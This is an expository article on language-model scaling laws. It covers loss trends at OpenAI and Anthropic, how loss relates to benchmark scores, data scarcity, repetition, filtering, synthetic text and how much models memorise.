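The amount of text limits large models in the same way. With 1 trillion training tokens, the loss of a model of any size would stay above 1.90. A compute-optimal model would reach 1.90 with about seven times as much text. Loss falls most when text and parameters increase together. Ten times as much text would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to 1.93, and also using ten times as many parameters would lower it to 1.89. Increasing both tenfold would take a hundred times the computation, and developers can keep doing so only while they can find enough new text.

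The later rows of the table extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind the formula, which used at most 500 billion tokens; 100 trillion is 200 times as many. At 100 trillion tokens, the original constants give a data term of 0.042 instead of 0.016, so with those constants more text remains useful for much longer. The formula also fitted poorly for five models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unexpectedly high losses. Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit.

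Tests with small models trained on a lot of text have been more encouraging. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens from experiments that used 300 times less computation. That model had about 640 tokens per parameter, far more than Chinchilla's 20 but only a third of the ratio in Morris and colleagues' example.

### The record at OpenAI and Anthropic

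Leading companies rarely publish their models' losses, so until recently outsiders could not check whether the curve continued at the largest scales. In November 2026 Pachocki released figures for 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them all on the same files from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Private code is a reasonable choice because a model is less likely to have seen it than a web page, but the results concern only the mildest kind of generalisation.

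Cotra and Denain of METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. These rates raise the probability that a model typically gives to the correct token by about 2 per cent and 17 per cent a year respectively. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model, which according to TheZvi is a further step ahead of GPT-6.2, the best released model.

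The size of the acceleration depends on how one draws the trend lines, because there are only about a dozen points and the steep part covers less than a year. The change would be large even at the low end of METR's current range, which is four to ten times faster according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

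TheZvi points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Later models did much better on the same files. If the measurements are sound, the unpredictability of the code was not what held the earlier models back, although their results alone could have suggested that OpenAI was close to the irreducible loss.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the cause of OpenAI's plateau was particular to OpenAI. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, also falls over time. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has probably fallen faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the curves can't show whose models predict better. But if a shortage of useful text or a limit of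 the method had stopped progress everywhere, Anthropic's loss should have flattened as well.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, suggests an explanation that needs no new discovery. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The break in the trend coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as the combined result of two years of research. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than it had managed to use in pretraining, so it could quickly follow Spud with larger models. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough to train one, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

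gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that other explanations should have to beat it. It fits the steadier fall at Anthropic, which did not have the same delay. It would also mean that the recent pace includes a good deal of catching up. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, METR's two lines give a fall of a little under 0.05 a year. That may be a better guide to the future than either line alone, although a company with more computing power and better methods might keep up the faster pace.

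### Measurement problems

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. TheZvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI says its test set is small. The measurement method could produce such an artefact in at least two ways.

The simplest way for average loss to rise without prediction getting worse is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the losses on all the tokens in a file add up to 1,000 and the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the average loss is 1.00. If a newer tokenizer uses longer tokens and cuts the file into 950, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of about 1.05. That increase of 0.05 would appear to cancel more than two years of progress at OpenAI's earlier rate.

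OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, and the new tokens are longer on this code, the models from GPT-4o onwards are better relative to GPT-4 than they appear. Part of the flat stretch would then come from the tokenizer change, and the real acceleration would be smaller. But the change can't explain the steep fall in 2026, because it came well before. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

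Newer models may instead have improved mainly at code. Companies have put more effort into programming, and Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. If a developer raised the share of code from 10 to 30 per cent and kept the total amount of text the same, the model would train on three times as much code. If only code helps with code and the refitted exponent applies, this would cut the data term for code by about a third. The loss on OpenAI's files would fall, even though the model was trained on no more text overall and might have become worse at predicting novels.

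Ivanov checked whether the choice of test text matters. He measured the base-model losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web pages, on code and on a miscellaneous mixture, using only text newer than the models' training data, and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his results changed little whichever set he used. This makes it less likely that a focus on code explains OpenAI's whole trend. It doesn't exclude a smaller effect, because OpenAI used files from a single company, while each of Ivanov's mixtures combined three datasets, and single datasets did not always agree so closely.

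### Data, size and method

OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date, and model size and training methods change over time along with the amount of text. Even perfectly measured losses would therefore not show what the additional text contributed. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would help separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods but would still combine the effects of model size and data. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although OpenAI built them at different times with different methods.

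The amount of information in a token also varies. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of a text collection. They varied three common ways of improving text: removing duplicates, filtering out poor documents by simple rules, and having a language model rewrite passages. As their title indicates, these treatments change the scaling curve itself. A trillion tokens of cleaned text and a trillion tokens of raw web pages are the same D in the formula, but they may lower the loss by different amounts. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that developers with better text should spend more of their computation on model size and less on additional tokens.

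Developers can therefore keep lowering loss by using better text, without adding much more of it. This means one year's progress can't prove either side of the argument about memorisation. Progress may be slow because a company used the wrong text or too small a model, even if more text would still help, and it may be fast because the company chose its text better rather than because it used more.

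The best evidence on how the amount of text itself affects prediction still comes from experiments like those of Hoffmann and colleagues, which train many models by the same method and vary only model size and the amount of data. In these experiments, adding new text lowered loss throughout the range tested. OpenAI's and Anthropic's records show that prediction has kept improving at far larger scales, through some combination of changes.

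### How well loss predicts task scores

A lower loss means better prediction on average, but it does not always mean that a model is better at answering questions, writing programs or solving problems. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. Real models are less extreme, and loss is often a good guide to capability among models trained in similar ways.

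Gadre and colleagues found a close relation between loss and the average error on a group of tests:

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, ε is the error rate of a model that predicts very badly, and k and γ are constants fitted to the results. As loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error rate drops. The curve, fitted to smaller models, predicted the average error of larger ones with 20 times less computation than the larger models needed.

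Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, studied whether it matters how a model reaches a given loss. They trained models of several sizes on the same collection of text and tested them repeatedly during training. A small model trained on a lot of text and a larger one trained on less scored about the same when their losses were equal. This suggests that reducing loss with more text helps as much as reducing it with more parameters. If the smaller models had only memorised passages from the extra text that were useless elsewhere, they should have scored worse than larger models with the same loss.

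The same experiments also show why loss can be a poor guide to a particular ability. On some tests, including school mathematics problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. A researcher who saw only the results from before the threshold could reasonably have concluded that better prediction did nothing for mathematics. TheZvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale.

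Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the experiments of Gadre and colleagues, taking 46 tests one by one. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 39 per cent of them. On the others, scores were erratic, did not change, jumped suddenly or got worse. Gadre and colleagues had averaged over 17 tests on which small models already did clearly better than guessing. Both results can be right, because averaging cancels much of the noise in individual tests, and small models' scores on tests far too hard for them are little help in predicting larger models' scores.

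Predictions for larger models are similarly mixed. Researchers used small models to forecast the test scores of two larger ones, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The forecasts came within 2 percentage points on four of eight tests and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Scores on those four tests varied a good deal between neighbouring stages of the same training run, so some of the error was noise that no method could have predicted.

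Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from loss, because loss depends on the probability of the correct answer, while the score depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 10 per cent and the most likely wrong option 8 per cent, with the rest going to other continuations. After more training, these two probabilities rise to 15 and 20 per cent. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 2.3 to 1.9, but the model now chooses the wrong option. To predict the score, we would also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

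More pretraining text can even make a model worse once it has been fine-tuned. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took a base model with 1 billion parameters at two stages of pretraining, after 2.3 trillion tokens and after 3 trillion, and trained both versions to follow instructions. The version that had read more text scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard tests. The researchers attributed this to long pretraining making the parameters more sensitive, so that later adjustments do more damage to what the model has learned. The model was very small for so much text, and larger ones may not have the problem at these amounts. Still, developers choosing between these two versions by loss would have picked the one that scored lower after instruction training.

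Ivanov's open-weight models are closer to the systems people use. Ivanov found that a base model's loss and the finished model's release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. This relation is strong across models ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. But it was fitted to 19 models and includes release date, which matters because methods other than pretraining were improving at the same time.

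Frontier models' loss and capability scores can improve at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Its loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR saw no matching acceleration in either the Epoch index or one of METR's own. Both indices cover many companies' models, so neither should follow OpenAI's loss exactly, but one might expect a change as large as the one in 2026 to have some visible effect on them.

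METR's researchers have proposed an explanation, according to Techkoll. Loss measures how well a base model predicts one token at a time, but a finished model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and some models gain more from this than others. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from better use of these tokens and its later progress mostly from better prediction, test scores could have risen steadily through both periods. Alternatively, the newest models may score so close to the maximum on many tests that an index can't show faster improvement. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving base models from before and after the break the same later training and token allowance, then comparing them on tests where neither scores near the maximum.

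## What happens when new text runs short

The usual scaling law assumes that every training token is new. Developers now train on so much text that they may soon have to reuse it, accept lower-quality text or generate their own. Reuse is the most directly relevant to memorisation, because a model that has memorised a passage predicts it better when it is repeated, so training loss can fall without any improvement on unseen text.

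### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out text too poor to train on and allows for several passes over the rest. They gave an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers would be using the whole stock. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) gives the same range for the stock and says it could plausibly be exhausted before 2027.

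If training sets keep growing at their recent rate, the tenfold uncertainty about the stock of text changes the date when it would run out by only about 2.3 years. The training sets of leading models have grown by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and at that growth rate the largest training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027.

The date also depends on how developers divide their computation between model size and training text. If they train compute-optimally, the stock is enough for a run of about 5 × 10^28 arithmetic operations, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. But developers often train smaller models on more text. If they used five times the compute-optimal amount of text, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundred times it would have run out in 2025. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used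 about ten times the optimal amount.

In 2022 the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, assuming that about half of it came from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better for training than such collections, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. Evidence that models can benefit from several passes over the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. The usable stock therefore grows as developers learn to use more of the text that exists.

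Developers could still make progress after new text ran out by enlarging their models. Villalobos and colleagues calculated from the original Chinchilla formula that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training before levelling off. The only avoidable loss left would then be the data term, which is 0.011 with the refitted constants and 0.031 with the original ones. Both figures are small, but they are extrapolated averages, and a shortage could still matter a great deal for subjects that make up a tiny share of the text.

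Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio could enlarge the public stock of training data tenfold or more, if models learn as much from them as from text. Private messages are a less likely source, because the law restricts their use and competing companies hold them.

### Repeating the same text

The cheapest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much a repeated token is worth. They fitted this formula:

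effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4 that sets how fast repetition loses its value. The effective data then replace D in the scaling law. The formula gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
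| 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

A second pass over the same text helps a model almost as much as new text. By the fortieth, another pass adds less than a tenth as much. But developers can't multiply the estimated 300 trillion tokens by 16 to get the effective supply, because that estimate already allows for repetition.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured loss on text the models had not seen, so the early repeats did improve generalisation, at least of the mildest kind. Models evidently don't learn everything from one pass over a passage that would help them predict other passages. Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, and a pattern that was too faint to learn the first time may be learnable the second time, after the model has learned simpler ones.

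### When repetition does harm

Repeating a small part of the text many times does much more damage than repeating all of it a few times. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues showed a model with 800 million parameters 0.1 per cent of its training set 100 times. Those repeats made up 10 per cent of the training tokens, and the rest appeared only once. The model predicted unseen text only about as well as a 400-million-parameter model trained without repeated text.

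The loss of fresh text can't explain this. Under the refitted scaling law, removing a tenth of the training tokens raises the data term by about 4 per cent, while halving the number of parameters raises the size term by 27 per cent. The repeated passages must themselves have done damage. Hernandez and colleagues found the worst damage at an intermediate number of repeats. They suggested that at this point the model can memorise the repeated text, but only by using a large part of its capacity. With fewer repeats it memorises little, and memorising a very small set repeated even more often uses little of that capacity.

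The repeated data badly damaged the models' ability to copy, a skill that works even on unfamiliar text. Language models contain circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. If a story has introduced a Captain Ferreira, an induction head helps predict "Ferreira" the next time "Captain" appears, even though no training document mentions this person. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models a paragraph repeated several times. When repeats made up only 3 per cent of the training tokens, at the most harmful frequency, some models copied about as well as normal models a third of their size, although their overall loss was barely worse.

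This is the most direct evidence that memorisation can absorb the gains from training. However, the experiment was designed to find the worst case, and developers can avoid much of the problem by removing duplicates. Ardalani and colleagues found that removing them saves far more computation than the reduction in text alone would account for, as one would expect if duplicates do harm as well as waste time.

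Repeating a whole dataset can also do harm if it goes on long enough. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, effective data level off but never fall, so extra passes can be useless but not damaging. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, for up to 16 passes, and found that loss on unseen text could rise. In their simplest formula, repeated tokens count as fully as new ones but bring a separate penalty for overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training text at the expense of prediction elsewhere:

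L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

P is a constant fitted to the results. The penalty doubles if a developer doubles the number of repeats, doubles the size of the model or halves the amount of unique text. This simple version predicted losses much better than the older formula, including on Muennighoff and colleagues' own published runs. More detailed versions fitted even better, and in those the penalty grew faster with repetition and model size.

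The two formulas give different ways to spend the same computation. For 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, the older formula gives a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, and the four-constant version of the new law gives one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had a lower loss (2.88, compared with 2.96 for the smaller). Larger models overfit faster, but on a fixed budget they are also trained for fewer passes. Here the product of parameters and repeats (passes after the first) falls from 5.7 billion to 4.4 billion.

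### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Part of the harm from repetition comes from training methods that developers chose for plentiful text, such as weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Patterns that recur in many passages keep counteracting this shrinkage, but a detail of one passage does so only when the model trains on that passage again. Stronger decay should therefore favour general patterns over stored details.

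Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low loss could go with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. With the usual settings, larger models and more passes over the text eventually made prediction worse. The best weight decay was about 30 times the usual strength, and with it loss kept falling as models grew. Similarly, Lovelace and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in weight decay cut the penalty constant in their formula by about 70 per cent.

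Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models separately and combining their predictions. Models that start from different random parameters tend to overfit in different ways, so combining them cancels some of the errors and keeps what they agree on. They estimated that many large models, each trained on the same 200 million tokens, would together match the baseline method's best loss with about a fifth of the text the baseline would need. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, so they also trained one model an eighth of the size to imitate the group, and it kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

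In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make memorised passages harder to recognise. They took the idea from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens and had seemed to overfit less than ordinary models. After many passes over 100 million tokens, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for an ordinary model. But strong weight decay reduced the diffusion model's loss to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from training the ordinary model with too little weight decay.

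Xu and colleagues then added token hiding to ordinary training. The model predicted the next token in each passage twice, once with the passage intact and once with random tokens hidden. To explain the method theoretically, they distinguish clues found in only one passage from clues that also work elsewhere. A rare name might identify a passage and let the model recall the rest. If training sometimes hides the name, the model has to learn to predict from clues that other passages share.

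The improvement was small but consistent. It grew from 0.006 in a model with 72 million parameters to 0.03 in one with 1.4 billion, and at the larger training sets tested, it was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The tokens where it helped most also fit the explanation. Many were ordinary, such as "of" or a comma, but followed unusual material such as rare names or garbled web text. The model trained in the usual way may have learned to rely too heavily on such details.

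All these experiments used less text than a small company's website archive might hold, and models that were very large for that amount. Leading companies train on far more text per parameter, so the same methods may help them less. Still, a different procedure recovered much of the lost generalisation from the same text, which undermines the idea that repeated passes must be wasted on memorisation.

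They also reveal a weakness in the scaling law for plentiful text. That law adds separate terms for model size and data, so doubling the amount of text should lower the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, having less text raised the loss of larger models more. Villalobos and colleagues kept the two terms separate when they calculated a hundredfold gain from growing models on a fixed stock of text, so the actual gain may be smaller.

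### Better text or more text

Developers can also improve the text they have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the contributions of better text and better models from 2019 to 2025. For each year they took a public text collection and a public recipe for building and training a model, then trained models using different combinations of text and recipe. They scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. At a budget of 10^19 operations, the newer text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

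The gain probably came mostly from the choice of training text rather than the amount. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest compute budget would train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even the oldest collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens, more than that model would need.

It is less clear that the better scores reflect better generalisation. Some recent collections use a program trained to pick the documents most likely to raise a model's performance. If the chosen documents resemble the tests, scores will rise because the training text covers more of the questions. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a case in which filtering with such a program could raise test scores without lowering loss on high-quality text. Patel and Han's result could reflect either better generalisation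 or training text that resembles the tests.

Patel and Han caution that their models were small and their test scores noisy. They add that counting saved computation undervalues improvements to models, many of which matter because they make very large training runs possible. They also caution that careful data selection may help small models most, because a small model has little room for useless material, while a large one may be able to absorb almost anything and still learn what is useful.

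Mohri and colleagues tested this last idea on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Developers usually discard most of it. One widely used filtering procedure, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1 per cent of the tokens in the researchers' sample, and a milder one, RefinedWeb, kept 13 per cent. The researchers took 670 million tokens, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes on each for as long as further training helped. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss. The test material consisted of cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic text, so training on unfiltered pages had improved prediction of much cleaner text.

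Even deliberately damaged documents could help. Mohri and colleagues added extra web pages whose words had been shuffled within each page. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with these pages at every amount of training. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without them, except when the scrambled text outnumbered the intact text eight to one. The researchers stopped that run while its loss was still falling. A scrambled sentence about Paris still places "Paris" near "France", so a model can learn something from it. Large models can apparently do so without also learning to scramble their words.

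Scrambling a page doesn't make it false, so the researchers' conclusion depends on the web being mostly right, or at least not consistently wrong. If enough pages said that the capital of France was Copenhagen, a model would presumably learn the wrong capital. In a small check of documents on four academic subjects, the researchers found at least ten times as many that supported the correct answers as contradicted them.

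Filtering remains useful when computation is scarce, and by Mohri and colleagues' estimates, it is scarce for even the largest pretraining runs. They predict that training on a collection of 240 trillion unfiltered tokens would outperform training on its RefinedWeb-filtered version only at around 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for those runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The prediction extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger.

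Patel and Han's result and Mohri and colleagues' result are compatible, because small models trained with little computation benefit from selected text, while large models with computation to spare benefit from more text. Ardalani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with QualityPajama, their suite of 23 versions of Common Crawl. The ranking of the versions changed with model size, amount of text and computation, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters varied by orders of magnitude. A filter that performs best in a small experiment may therefore be the wrong choice for a large model.

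### Text written by models

Developers can produce synthetic text, meaning text written by a model, in almost any quantity. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or over 36 trillion a year. A model trained on such text may learn the mistakes and omissions of the model that wrote it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case of training on model-written text in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for them, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. After several generations, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare material disappears first. If one document in 10,000 mentions a fact and a model writes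 10,000 documents with the same frequencies, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions it, which would leave the next model no way to learn it.

Model collapse, in which models get worse as each one trains on the previous one's output, depends on discarding the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using generated data: replacing the old data or adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 it is 100 times the original. If each generation's data is added to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the original. Developers who keep their human-written text are closer to the second case.

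Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that a model will learn anything new from synthetic text. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, analysed mixtures in which the synthetic part omits rare knowledge. This simplification is reasonable because common ways of generating text discard improbable tokens or make them less likely. They rank pieces of knowledge from most to least common and assume that the piece at rank i appears with frequency proportional to i^(−β), where β measures how quickly frequency falls with rank. The synthetic text covers only the first k ranks, and π is the share of real text in the mixture.

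The model learns quickly until it has seen about k^β examples, which cover most of the common knowledge. Progress then stalls until the total reaches about k^β/π. If β is 1.5, synthetic text covers the 1,000 most common items (k) and a tenth of the mixture is real (π), the plateau runs from roughly 32,000 examples to 320,000. After that, the model learns rare items at a rate that depends only on the amount of real text. Wang and colleagues observed this pattern in an arithmetic task and an image task, but those results don't show that the exact breakpoints apply to large-scale pretraining. A developer who saw a plateau in pretraining might wrongly conclude that data had stopped helping, when the model had only seen too few real examples.

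Synthetic text can do better than this if something outside the model supplies information. A program that checks proofs or runs code can pick out the correct attempts, as in AlphaProof's training. If a model writes 1,000 solutions and the checker accepts one, identifying that solution supplies about 10 bits of information that the model didn't have. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 generated trillions of tokens of practice this way from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, though this was in reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

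Existing documents can also supply the information. For nine of the QualityPajama collections, a language model rewrote some or all of the web pages as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. Rewriting adds no facts, but it can make a fact easier to learn, and a model trained on several wordings of a fact gains less from storing any one of them exactly. Ardalani and colleagues found that mixtures of rewritten and original pages consistently produced better results than either alone, and that the best proportions depended on model size and available computation.

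Synthetic text can add more in some subjects than in others. For an obscure programming language, a model can write thousands of exercises and keep the programs that run correctly. But generating more text will not reveal where a person was born if none of the original documents mention it.

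## How much a model memorises, and whether memorising crowds out learning

Passages repeated many times in the training data can take up capacity that a model needs for general patterns. Whether this also happens in ordinary pretraining depends on how much a model can store, how much of that capacity individual passages take up, and whether storing them interferes with learning general patterns.

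### Measuring memorisation in bits

To separate memorisation from the general pattern, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a second one, the reference model, which stands for that pattern. If the trained model gives a passage x the probability p(x) and the reference model gives it r(x), then:

unintended memorisation of x = log₂ max[p(x), r(x)] − log₂ r(x)

Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in a thousand. Encoding the passage takes about 20 bits with the reference model and 10 with the trained one, so the trained model has memorised about 10 bits. If the trained model predicts the passage worse than the reference model does, its memorisation score is zero. These bits are called "unintended" memorisation to distinguish them from the general knowledge that developers want a model to acquire.

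Random text gives a clean measure of capacity because it has no general patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and each string 704. The models memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, except for the very largest sets, which apparently needed longer training. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 of these strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits added no capacity.

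The researchers then repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. This time total memorisation rose with the amount of text and then fell. Loss on unseen text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, and improved quickly once the set exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. One explanation is that, as the compression argument predicts, a model without room to store every passage has to reuse information across passages, and so learns general patterns.

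Part of the fall in memorisation comes from how the researchers measured it. A passage scores zero if a small model predicts it worse than the reference model does, even if the small model retained something from it. The reference model was better at predicting text overall, so more passages scored zero as the small models' training sets grew. Extraction tests give more direct evidence of the fall. Models trained on very few passages could complete all of them exactly from the first 32 tokens, while models trained on the largest sets completed their training passages almost no more often than unseen passages.

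The experiment also used far more repetition than ordinary pretraining. A million training steps with 2,048 strings each would take a model through a set of 100,000 strings about 20,000 times. The results therefore show what happens when the data exceed a model's capacity, but a large model that sees most passages once does not necessarily fill its capacity with memorised text before it learns general patterns. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of openly published language models, and found that memorisation and generalisation emerged at roughly the same time, early in pretraining.

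### What fits in a large model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model, 15 trillion tokens, at around 7 terabytes, about 1,900 times that capacity. At four bytes of text per token, it would be closer to 60 terabytes.

The model can store only about 0.002 bits per training token. The earlier estimate for Chinchilla was 0.8 bits, because it counted all 16 bits of every parameter as storage. Stored passages therefore explain even less of the gain in prediction than that estimate suggested.

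Morris and colleagues found further support for this when they tried to tell which passages a model had trained on by checking whether its loss on them was unusually low. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the test's score fell from 0.96 to 0.55 as the training set grew from 19 million to 171 million examples, where guessing would score 0.5. Their fitted law predicts that the test would do no better than guessing on an average passage if the model was trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as most current models are.

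These calculations extrapolate capacity from models at least 400 times smaller. Capacity might not keep growing in proportion to model size, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger than estimated to close the gap.

More importantly, averages hide the texts a model has memorised best. At 2.9 bits per token, a novel of 130,000 tokens takes about 380,000 bits, so 3.6 gigabytes could hold more than 70,000 novels if the model stored nothing else. A model can thus recite a famous book while holding almost nothing specific about the average web page. The risk of extraction also varies greatly among memorised passages. Cooper and colleagues point out that two passages can both count as extracted even if one would take about 2 attempts to appear and the other about 500.

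How much a model memorises a passage depends heavily on how often the passage is repeated, but also on how much other text the model trains on. *Hubble* (2025) tested this by inserting chosen passages into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using 100 billion or 500 billion tokens in total. The models memorised the same insertions less when they trained on more text, an effect called dilution. Adding data can therefore reduce memorisation of a particular passage, as long as the number of copies doesn't grow with the corpus.

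### How models store facts

A model may know a fact without having memorised any one sentence that states it. To measure how much of this knowledge models store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They varied the wording, so a model gained little from storing whole sentences.

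After enough training, the models held about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. One person's details take up roughly 50 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters could hold nearly 4 million people's details. The researchers estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more facts than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The models could also use this knowledge to answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" and, after fine-tuning, to compare two people's birthdays.

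The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, while Morris and colleagues counted everything their models stored about exact strings. Both figures also depend on training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to see each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored only 1. One pass through a web archive might show a model the capital of the United States a million times, but a village's founding date only once or twice. A model may therefore fail to store rare facts because it sees them too few times, even when it has plenty of unused capacity.

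Junk text in the training data can reduce how many useful facts a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts seen 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's name could have the same effect. The models learned without instruction which source was worth storing, so limited capacity is not the only reason memorising one thing can displace another.

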